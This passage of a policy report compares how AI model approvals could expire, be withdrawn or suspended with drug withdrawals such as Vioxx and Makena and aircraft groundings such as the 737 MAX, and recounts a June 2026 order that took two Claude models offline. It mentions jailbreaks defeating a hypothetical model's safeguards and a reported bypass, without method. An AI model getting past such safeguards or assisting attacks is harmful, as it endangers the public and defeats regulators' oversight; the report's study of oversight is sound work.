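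### Approvals that expire

Retesting a model changes nothing unless the result affects its approval. An approval can stand until it is withdrawn, or it can lapse unless it is renewed, as approvals of medicines sometimes do. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear.

Heron's new score was 45%, give or take about 10 points, against a limit of 40%. If the approval stands until the authority withdraws it, the authority has to prove that Heron's true success rate is above 40%. It can't, because the true rate could be 35%, so Heron stays on the market. If the approval is about to lapse, the company has to prove that the rate is no higher than 40%. It can't, because the true rate could be 55%, so Heron comes off the market unless the company can show that its safeguards are reliable. With this margin of error, any score between about 30% and 50% leads to opposite outcomes under the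 two systems.

An expiry date also determines who is harmed when the authority is slow. If approvals expire, a backlog of applications can force a harmless model off the market and cut off its customers, whereas an approval without an expiry date keeps a dangerous model on sale for as long as the authority fails to test it. A law could extend the old approval while the authority considers an application that arrived on time, but a company with a dangerous model would then benefit from the delay.

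The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to renew a disclosure statement every year, and without a current one they could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. However, the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so renewing it would give the government no information about safety. Under the bill's emergency powers, by contrast, a model withdrawn as dangerous would come back if the government did nothing. According to the House's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an order against such a model would expire after 45 or 90 days, the government could renew a final order only on a fresh finding, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.

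Under the EU code, a developer may keep offering a model only while the developer itself finds the risks acceptable. The developer therefore has to show that the risks are acceptable and is also the first to judge whether it has done so, although the Commission can order measures of its own.

An authority could use an expiring approval for a model's first year, when it knows least about the model and attackers have few substitutes for it, and a standing approval after that. This would put the burden of proof on the developer when a mistake is likely to do the most harm.

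### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Renewal would be slow and expensive if the developer had to prove everything again. A safety case can reduce the work. Stelling and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For frontier AI, the argument is usually based on one or more of these claims: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

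Heron's original safety case included the argument that the model could not reliably attack industrial control systems. The new score refuted that argument, so the company could replace it with one about its classifiers. The rest of the case, including any evidence about biology, would stay the same, and nobody would need to repeat the tests behind it.

The new argument depends on different facts. Under the old one, a reported jailbreak hardly mattered, because it could only unlock an ability that Heron was thought not to have. Now a single universal jailbreak would defeat the whole case. A good safety case lists the evidence that would overturn each claim, and the authority can use that list to identify the events that should trigger a test. The conditions that developers must list in their Model Reports under the EU code serve the same purpose.

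A developer could abuse the freedom to revise a safety case by producing a new argument each time an old one fails. The EU code requires every updated report to include a log of what changed and why, so a reviewer can at least see how many arguments the developer has abandoned.

Anthropic's current policy relies on arguments of this kind rather than on fixed safety levels, and the company acknowledges that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. Mowshowitz objects that the company judges its own arguments: "They decide what is a good argument." Updating a safety case is useful only if someone outside the company can reject the new version.

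### Cost, staff and superseded models

Repeated testing costs more in skilled labour than in computing. AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt for its largest budget. At that rate, running Heron's 100 exercises five times each would cost roughly $5,000. Skilled people also have to find the best new software, adapt the tests and interpret the results. The EU code limits this work by letting developers use automated checks between full assessments and keep any earlier results that still apply.

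The shortage of evaluators is more serious. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety part assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they warned that the AI Act's computation threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier, which an event rule requires. Testing the leading model of each of 15 companies every quarter would take 60 tests a year, while testing 300 models that often would take 1,200.

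The American proposals address the shortage with funding and a delayed start. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, along with higher pay for technical experts. Under the July bill, the duty to obtain assessments every six months would start at least a year after the government licensed the first auditor able to take on a client. For now, frequent testing is realistic only if authorities concentrate on the few most capable models, as both Toner's proposal and the EU's six-month rule do.

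Older models often don't need separate capability tests. If a new elicitation method fails to push a company's strongest model over a danger limit, it will probably not push a weaker one over it either, so one test can clear several models. But a jailbreak that fails on the new model may still work on an older one, so each older model needs its own safeguard tests for as long as the company sells it, even if its users will soon move on.

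## How do medicines lose their approval?

Medicines regulators have decades of experience with both open-ended and time-limited approvals. In the United States, a drug's approval normally stands until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdraws it. In the European Union, a new medicine's approval expires after five years unless the regulator renews it.

### Withdrawal in the United States

Section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 355(e)) sets out the grounds for withdrawing a drug's approval. The main grounds are that experience shows the drug to be unsafe, that new evidence leaves its safety unproven, that substantial evidence of its effect is lacking, or that the application contained a false statement. The new evidence may come from patients or from test methods unavailable at the time of approval. Heron's second score would count as new evidence of this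 kind because it came from better agent software.

The law also lets the FDA withdraw a drug's approval by showing that the evidence no longer establishes its safety, without the usual burden of proving that the drug is dangerous. Under a similar rule, a score of 45% with a margin of error of 10 points could be enough to reopen Heron's approval.

To withdraw a drug's approval, the FDA first notifies the company of its grounds and offers a hearing, under the eCFR regulation *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*. The company has 30 days to ask for the hearing and 60 days to submit its evidence. The FDA can refuse the hearing if the evidence raises no real dispute of fact. Otherwise a presiding officer hears both sides, the FDA decides, and the company can appeal to a federal court. The drug can stay on sale until that decision.

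In an emergency, *P.L. 75–717* (1938, Social Security Administration copy) allows the health secretary to suspend an approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The company then gets an expedited hearing. Only the secretary can use this power, and may not delegate it to the FDA.

A secretary has removed only one drug this way, according to the James Lind Library's *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program*. The drug was phenformin, a diabetes treatment that caused fatal build-ups of lactic acid in the blood. A consumer organisation petitioned for its suspension in April 1977, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the court's *Memorandum and Order*. By then other countries had banned phenformin, several diabetes clinics had stopped using it, and the FDA had recommended withdrawal. Quimbee's case summary, *Forsham v. Califano*, lists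 these among the secretary's grounds, along with studies suggesting several deaths a month. Seven diabetes specialists and six patients sued to keep the drug, according to the judge, Corcoran (1977), but the suspension remained in place.

Estimates of phenformin's death risk ranged from 60 to 1,000 per million users. A later secretary, Margaret Heckler, used those figures as a benchmark when she considered suspending the painkiller phenylbutazone. After comparing the risks, she asked for label changes instead of suspending the drug (Pink Sheet, *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*).

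Regulators take steps short of withdrawing approval far more often. The FDA can send doctors a safety communication or require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. It can also restrict distribution to doctors and pharmacies that enrol in a safety programme. For example, the acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so patients who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests to get it.

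A company may also stop sales while the regulator considers such measures. The maker of the leukaemia drug Iclusig did so in 2013 after a trial raised safety concerns. The FDA concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks if the company took specific precautions, and expected sales to resume by the end of the year. A later trial confirmed that the drug worked, according to the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022).

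### Expiry dates in the European Union

Under the EU's 2004 medicines regulation, a company must apply for renewal at least nine months before a medicine's first five-year approval runs out. The European Medicines Agency then weighs the medicine's benefits and risks again. After one renewal the approval normally lasts indefinitely, although safety concerns can justify a second five-year term instead.

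The EU also grants conditional approvals, which let a medicine for an unmet need go on sale with less complete data than usual. These approvals must be renewed every year. Each time, the company must report on the studies it still has to complete, and the regulator can refuse renewal if it is unhappy with the progress.

Companies also send regulators periodic safety reports, normally every six months for a medicine's first two years on sale, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that. The reports are most frequent when regulators know least about the medicine, a pattern that would also suit an AI model. In an emergency, a member state can immediately suspend a medicine's use on its own territory. It must tell the European Commission and the agency by the next working day, and the EU then decides on a common response.

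Fixed renewals have critics even in the EU. In 2023 the European Commission proposed reducing paperwork by dropping the five-year renewal for most medicines.

### Vioxx and the limits of waiting for reports

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller that the American company Merck sold mainly for arthritis. US and European regulators approved it in 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Experts at first favoured the second explanation, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* From April 2002 the label carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes, but the drug stayed on sale.

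In September 2004, a placebo trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel showed that taking the drug for more than 18 months doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September. News On 6 reported that Merck's president told Congress the company had acted within four days of learning of the result. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion the year before, according to PBS (2004). Merck offered to reimburse patients for tablets they still had, which made this a recall as well as a withdrawal. The European Medicines Agency reported that EU regulators met Merck on 4 and 5 October to review the data, after the drug had left the market.

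The response came four days after the second trial, but more than four years after the first. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that as many as 139,000 Americans may have suffered serious side effects and that 30% to 40% of them probably died (Los Angeles Times, 2004). That would be roughly 42,000 to 56,000 deaths. Graham extrapolated from the risks seen in trials; nobody could count the deaths directly.

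The heart attacks caused by the painkiller Vioxx could not be counted, because heart attacks are common and a doctor whose 74-year-old patient has one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) write in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected reactions, and that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. They used British medical records to test whether an active search would have found the danger sooner. They took about 3,200 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and compared each person's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same person's use in earlier periods. This kept lasting differences between people, such as inherited risk, from distorting the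 result.

The risk showed up in data from the first two years of sales, more than three years before the withdrawal. The estimate at that point was imprecise, ranging from about a twofold to an eightfold increase. A more conventional comparison between patients needed three years of data, and over the whole period it found only an 18% higher risk. The researchers also knew which harm to look for, whereas a regulator searching thousands of combinations of drugs and illnesses would get many false alarms. But a regulator could have used the existing records to check this particular suspicion after the 2000 trial.

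### Makena and the missing deadline

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it through accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition to be sold based on an indirect measure of benefit. In a trial of 463 women, those given the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that their babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to test whether they were.

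The second trial enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. Serious complications or death affected 5.4% of the babies in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group. The drug did not even reproduce its original effect, as 23% of women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, against 22% on placebo. It then took years to remove:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena on condition of a second trial |
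| 2018 | The second trial ends |
| October 2019 | Outside advisers vote 16–0 that it failed to confirm a benefit to babies |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal; the company requests a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place; advisers vote 15–0 on the same question |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and eight generic versions |

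The Makena hearing lasted three days, but the whole procedure took 30 months from the proposal. Granting the hearing took ten months. Preparing it took another fourteen, during which the presiding officer dealt with disputes over document requests and drew up questions for the advisers (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*). The earlier estimate for AI models allowed half a month for a decision, so the delay from a procedure like Makena's would outweigh any gain from testing more often. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, spent nearly $700 million on the drug from 2018 to 2021, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag*.

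The company, Covis, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and that Makena might still help those at higher risk. The FDA's drug centre looked for a benefit in subgroups, including American women, Black women and women with several risk factors, and found none. The trial had relied on other countries partly because of the approval itself, since American women became harder to recruit for a placebo trial once the drug was on sale. Russia and Ukraine supplied 61% of the participants. The drug centre expected another adequate trial to take at least ten years while Makena stayed on the market.

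Makena was unusual mainly because its maker, Covis, resisted withdrawing it. Companies often withdraw a drug, or one of its uses, voluntarily when a required trial fails, and the FDA's power to force a withdrawal gives it leverage in discussions with them. FDA figures show that 34 of 282 accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal by mid-2022. Covis eventually offered to withdraw Makena too, but with time for patients to finish their 21-week treatment. The FDA's drug centre did not agree to the plan and asked for a final decision, as Contemporary OB/GYN's *Covis withdraws Makena from the market* reported.

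The US health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had missed a planned completion date, four of them by between five and nearly twelve years. The inspector general put Medicare and Medicaid spending on the drugs with late trials at more than $18 billion over four years. A company already selling its product has little to gain from a trial that might end those sales.

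Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report progress about every six months. Failing to pursue the trial diligently is now a violation in itself. Congress also replaced the hearing with a shorter procedure in which the company gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The FDA must consult an outside advisory committee only if the company asks and no such committee has already considered the matter. Witten noted that withdrawals already in progress stayed under the old rules, so Makena's continued under them.

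An AI licence that requires further testing after release would need the same features. The developer should have to start the tests before release and finish them by a fixed deadline, and missing the deadline should have a consequence that doesn't depend on proving the model dangerous.

### How often problems appear, and how late

Safety problems often emerge after approval, not only in famous cases such as Vioxx and Makena. A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one safety event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval, Healio (2017) reported. The events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals.

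The delay arises because trials are often too small and short to reveal rare or slow-developing harms. Most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common FDA approved drugs*. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one such death, but about ten would occur among 100,000 users. The heart risk in the Vioxx placebo trial emerged only after 18 months.

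Downing argued that the later warnings also show the FDA doing its job. That is fair, since a regulator that didn't look for problems after approval would issue no warnings. Drugs with accelerated approval had more safety events than other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety events for 36 of the 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, with a median of 2.2 years to the first event.

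The widest survey of withdrawals is Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson's *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016). They searched regulators' databases and medical literature for medicines withdrawn because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. In 71% of cases, the best evidence was case reports, which are accounts of individual patients rather than controlled studies. That share fell from 85% for medicines launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group had only 26 medicines.

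For medicines launched after 1960, the median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal was three years. Reports appeared sooner after launch as the decades passed, but the time from report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently. Countries also disagreed, with 179 of the 462 medicines withdrawn in only one country and 43 withdrawn worldwide. The survey covers only withdrawn medicines, so it can't show how many dangerous ones stayed on sale.

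### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug's molecule does not gain abilities after approval. Regulators learn more about it over time, so ten years of safe use is good evidence that it is safe. A model's good record is much weaker evidence, because new software can give the model abilities it did not have while that record was built. The nearest medical equivalent is misuse, as when people crush slow-release painkillers to get the whole dose at once, although the drug's strength is known from the start. Abuse and dependence accounted for 52 of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues found.

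Regulators can also estimate a drug's deaths per million users, as they did for phenformin, and weigh them against its benefits. An AI model, by contrast, might serve millions of people harmlessly for a year and then help one of them attack a water supply. That attack might be the first harm reported, so regulators would have no rising rate to detect beforehand. Testers can, however, demonstrate a model's dangerous ability without hurting anyone, which is seldom possible with a drug. An AI authority could therefore act before any harm occurs, but it would have to base its case on what someone might do with the ability instead of on recorded harm.

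Warnings also work differently for drugs and AI models. A patient who reads that a drug may damage the liver has good reason to be careful, and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it. But a precise description of what a model can do would be useful to someone planning an attack. Restricted distribution is a better precedent because it limits who gets the product and doesn't rely on the user's good intentions.

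Pharmacies can return a withdrawn medicine, and any remaining stock eventually runs out or expires. When the FDA withdrew Makena, it acknowledged that some stock was already in circulation and advised patients with questions to talk to their healthcare provider. A downloaded copy of a model's weights never runs out, and its owner can make more. If a model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider can stop it everywhere at once, which leaves customers with no remaining supply to use while they find a replacement.

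## How are aircraft grounded and returned to service?

Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft within hours and hear objections afterwards. The American drug regulator, by contrast, took 30 months to remove Makena from the market over its maker's objections. Aviation regulators seldom have to choose between leaving a product alone and banning it, because most of their orders let an aircraft fly again as soon as a mechanic has fixed it.

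### Certificates, directives and grounding orders

An airliner needs two approvals to fly. The country responsible for the company that designed the aircraft issues a type certificate, which covers the design. The country where the aircraft is registered issues a certificate of airworthiness, which covers that particular aircraft. A Boeing 737 registered in Indonesia therefore has a design approved by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and an airworthiness certificate from Indonesia.

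When a fault turns up in service, the authority normally leaves the type certificate in place and issues an airworthiness directive. This is a binding order that identifies the aircraft concerned, describes the danger and sets out what owners must do and by when. EASA (2025), the EU's aviation safety agency, notes in one of these orders that nobody may operate an affected aircraft except as the directive requires. A similar rule for AI could forbid anyone to run Heron without the new classifier. It would apply to the hospital in the Heron example, whose own copy is unaffected by a withdrawal.

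An authority usually publishes a draft directive and invites comments. It can issue an emergency directive without consulting the public if the danger is urgent. The FAA sends emergency directives directly to known owners, and they take effect on receipt.

A grounding order forbids flight until the authority lifts it. The law professor Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the FAA issues such orders under emergency powers from Congress, without going to court first. A directive can have the same effect in practice if it requires a repair before the next flight, because the aircraft stays grounded while engineers devise the repair. After two lithium-ion battery incidents in January 2013, for example, an FAA directive barred Boeing 787s from flying until their operators had modified the battery system by an approved method.

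### What countries owe each other

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the common standards but cannot ground an aircraft. It is not a global regulator and has no policing powers, according to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021). ICAO says that applying its standards is a "sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities".

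The airworthiness standards in Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, divide the work between the state of design, which certified the type, and the states of registry, which register the individual aircraft. ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014) describes how information passes between them. When a country first registers an aircraft of a given type, it tells the state of design, which then knows whom to warn. The state of design must send the states of registry the safety measures it has found necessary, and must tell them if it suspends or revokes the type certificate. Each state of registry either adopts a measure or assesses it and decides what to do. Airlines report faults to the company responsible for the design.

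This system depends heavily on the judgement of the state of design. Under Annex 8, as quoted by Brazil in ICAO's *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), that state must send information that it "has found necessary" for safe operation. A regulator that underestimates a danger therefore has no duty to report it. Brazil also pointed out that the duty doesn't cover many of the manufacturer's technical publications, which foreign regulators and airlines can get only on commercial terms.

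Article 33 of the convention requires countries to recognise airworthiness certificates issued by the state where an aircraft is registered. But the convention also gives every state "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, as ICAO restated in December 2025. These principles conflicted in March 2019, when several countries closed their airspace to the Boeing 737 Max while the United States still considered it safe. FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual recognition* describes the bans as appearing to contradict Article 33.

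### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed. A faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down. In early November, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots of the procedure for such a malfunction. The directive did not require changes to MCAS, which Boeing was redesigning.

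In December, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged. Assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly if MCAS activated wrongly, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The *Final Committee Report* by the majority staff of the US House Transportation Committee described that assumption as far too optimistic. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

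The prediction amounts to one crash every two years for the full fleet. By March 2019 the fleet had only 387 aircraft. If the risk is proportional to the number of aircraft, that means about one crash every 25 years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, seven months after the analysis, so the chance of a crash before then would have been about 2%. An official who trusted these figures might have thought it reasonable to wait. The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the analysis.

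On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346. Under the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash within about three months of the analysis was roughly 1%. Even before anyone had examined the wreckage, the second crash was evidence that the FAA had greatly underestimated the risk.

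China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019. The same day, the FAA told other countries that it lacked the data to draw conclusions or act. The European regulator grounded the MAX on 12 March, by which time Australia and Singapore had also done so. That evening the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, announced that its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". On 13 March Canada joined some 40 other countries that had barred the MAX, the Associated Press reported (Miller and Gillies, 2019). The FAA grounded it a few hours later. Its order covered US airlines everywhere and all other operators in US territory, but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

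### Why the certifying country acted last

The official explanation is that the evidence changed. The US Department of Transportation's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and newly refined satellite data. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that Elwell referred to wreckage that showed how the aircraft was configured just after take-off. FAA (2019) told foreign authorities in a notice that the investigations had found "some similarities between the two accidents". On this account, the FAA waited for physical evidence linking the crashes, while other regulators acted on suspicion.

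The congressional investigation suggests another explanation, that the FAA was slow to doubt its own decision to approve the MAX. A draft internal review from February 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS. That month, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two committee leaders as a "one-off". The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The FAA's head of aviation safety had spent four years at a trade association that represents Boeing, although he played no part in certifying the MAX.

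Both explanations may be partly true. The FAA wanted proof that the aircraft was unsafe before acting, and a regulator may want more proof the closer it is to the manufacturer. The other regulators apparently thought that two crashes of a new model in less than five months were enough. Heron's borderline second score raised the same question of which side has the burden of proof.

The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, called the country-by-country groundings "globally haphazard" and argued for harmonised decisions based on evidence. Contradictory rules are a problem for airlines, but in March 2019 a harmonised decision would probably have meant waiting for the FAA.

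### Conditions for flying again

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, and replaced it with a directive that listed what each aircraft needed before it could fly. Boeing had redesigned MCAS so that it used two sensors instead of one and did not activate repeatedly. Mechanics had to install the new software and reroute some wiring for the horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that MCAS moved.

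Before US airlines could fly the redesigned aircraft again, the FAA also had to approve each airline's revised pilot training programme. Boeing had told airlines before the crashes that pilots moving from the older 737 did not need simulator training, but it began recommending this training in January 2020. Airlines had to do maintenance on aircraft that had been parked for months. The FAA kept the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new aircraft built during the grounding. Aviation authorities from other countries also reviewed the redesign.

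Perez points out that the grounding order set no date for the aircraft's return and did not make it depend on the end of the accident investigation. What mattered was proof that the danger had been removed. Each major regulator decided for itself when it had enough proof:

| Authority | Stopped the MAX | Cleared its return | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 | about 33 months |
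| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 | about 22 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | about 22 months |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 | 20 months |

The United States was the last of these to ground the MAX and the first to clear it. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. The dates alone can't show how much of the extra delay was due to safety concerns, since a foreign regulator can have commercial or political motives too.

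### The Airbus A320 in November 2025

On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue Airbus A320 dipped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost a little height, but the autopilot stayed on and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus identified a possible cause, a malfunction in one of the computers that control the aircraft's pitch. According to EASA, a software update had introduced the weakness, which news reports linked to solar flares. In the worst case, the fault could have moved the aircraft sharply enough to overload its structure.

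Airbus sent an alert to airlines on Friday 28 November, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) repeats the directive's main terms. Operators had to replace the computer or restore an earlier version of the software before an affected aircraft flew again, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The directive also prohibited operators from putting the faulty version on other aircraft.

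The FAA adopted the European directive on the same day, under an agreement that lets it rely on the authority that certified the design. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the order covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the work. The work would take three hours per aircraft and cost $255 in labour. The FAA formally published the rule in January and accepted comments until 19 February, long after the emergency had ended.

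Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed work by Monday 1 December. On most aircraft, a mechanic carried a device called a data loader into the cockpit and installed the earlier software through a cable (Dawn, *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified*, 2025). Some older aircraft needed a new computer, which took longer. EasyJet and Wizz Air finished the work over the weekend without cancelling a flight, but the Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets for dates up to 8 December. News reports called the operation a recall, although the A320 as a type was never grounded. Aircraft with a sound computer kept flying, ch-aviation (2025) noted.

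The first alert did not include the serial numbers of the affected aircraft, and Airbus did not have complete, up-to-date records of which software version each one used, so airlines spent much of the first day finding this out. At least one large airline also had too few data loaders to update dozens of aircraft quickly.

### What AI regulators could borrow

The A320 case shows that an authority can order an urgent fix without withdrawing a whole product. That directive removed the suspect software. The emergency directive after the Lion Air crash also stopped short of a grounding, but it failed. It left the faulty software in place and relied on pilots to respond correctly within seconds. For Heron, a warning asking customers to watch for misuse would resemble the Lion Air directive. A rollback to an earlier model without the fault would be closer to the A320 directive, and so would a mandatory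 classifier that testers had shown to work.

Some fixes of this kind can be made remotely. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature, and Perez notes that the "recall" was an over-the-air software update that took no cars off the road. An AI provider can similarly update a model on its own servers.

Aviation also shows why a suspension order should state what a product must achieve before it can return. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specified when a stopped system may resume. A suspension order for Heron could require that the company install a new classifier, that two independent teams fail to get past it in a fixed number of hours, and that the hospital confirm it has updated its copy. The order could also let the developer and approved testers keep using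 the model to find and check a repair, which would be the equivalent of the flights without passengers.

Independent regulators can correct one that has become too close to the industry. China and Europe did this to a limited extent in March 2019, when they grounded the 737 MAX one or two days before the FAA, but neither had grounded it in the four months after the Lion Air crash. Their reviews of the redesign may have mattered more, because they examined the aircraft themselves instead of relying on the FAA's judgement. A second country could check an AI model in a similar way only if its testers had access to the model and to the results of earlier tests.

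### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aircraft are few and slow to build, each one is on a national register, and anyone who flew a grounded one would be easy to spot. In March 2019, the worldwide 737 MAX fleet consisted of 387 aircraft at 59 airlines, so regulators could reach every operator. Downloaded model weights, by contrast, are easy to copy, and no authority keeps a register of the copies.

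Airlines also want the repair, because a crash would kill their passengers and crew and could ruin the company. Most will install a safer computer as soon as they can. Many users of an AI model would cooperate for similar reasons, but someone who wants to attack a water-treatment plant would keep the version without the new classifier, which would still be easy to do even if a directive made it illegal.

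A grounded aircraft is harmless while it sits at the airport, but a suspended model remains on its developer's servers, where employees may continue to use it and thieves may try to steal it. An order that stops public access would therefore also need to cover security and internal use.

The comparison with aircraft is too pessimistic in one respect, because a provider that runs a model only on its own servers knows where it is running and can change or withdraw it directly. Airbus did not know exactly which aircraft had the faulty software, and it had to wait for mechanics to visit thousands of cockpits.

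The length of the review is a more serious difficulty. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, under 6% of the 30-year life it assumed for the fleet. In the earlier example, Heron is on sale for 18 months, so a 20-month suspension would outlast the product. A regulator that meant to allow the model back could end up withdrawing it permanently by taking as long over the review as the FAA did.

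## What happened when the US government forced two Claude models offline in June 2026?

The US Commerce Department lifted its order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after 18 days, whereas the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Officials said they acted because Anthropic would not take a security warning seriously, while Anthropic said they had overreacted to a minor bypass. The government has kept much of its evidence secret, so outsiders can only partly check the two accounts.

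### Three days on the market

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about a way past Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
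| 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| 12 June, about 10pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The department clears Mythos 5 for a list of organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

The details of the calls come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relied largely on unnamed sources on both sides. The shutdown time it gives matches the log kept by Willison, whose script stopped getting replies at 9:59pm Eastern time.

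A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the release and that nobody had objected. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. If they are right, officials reversed an approval within three days because of new information about the model's safeguards.

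That information came mainly from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks.

The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's call, whereas the earlier estimate of delays allowed half a month for a decision. An authority can evidently act much faster than that if the provider runs the model on servers it controls. But Anthropic had little time to respond. According to its source, the caller at 1pm spoke of a "national security threat" and gave no further details.

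### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order also covered "deemed exports". Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The requirement would last until the department revised or withdrew it in another letter, and a breach could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

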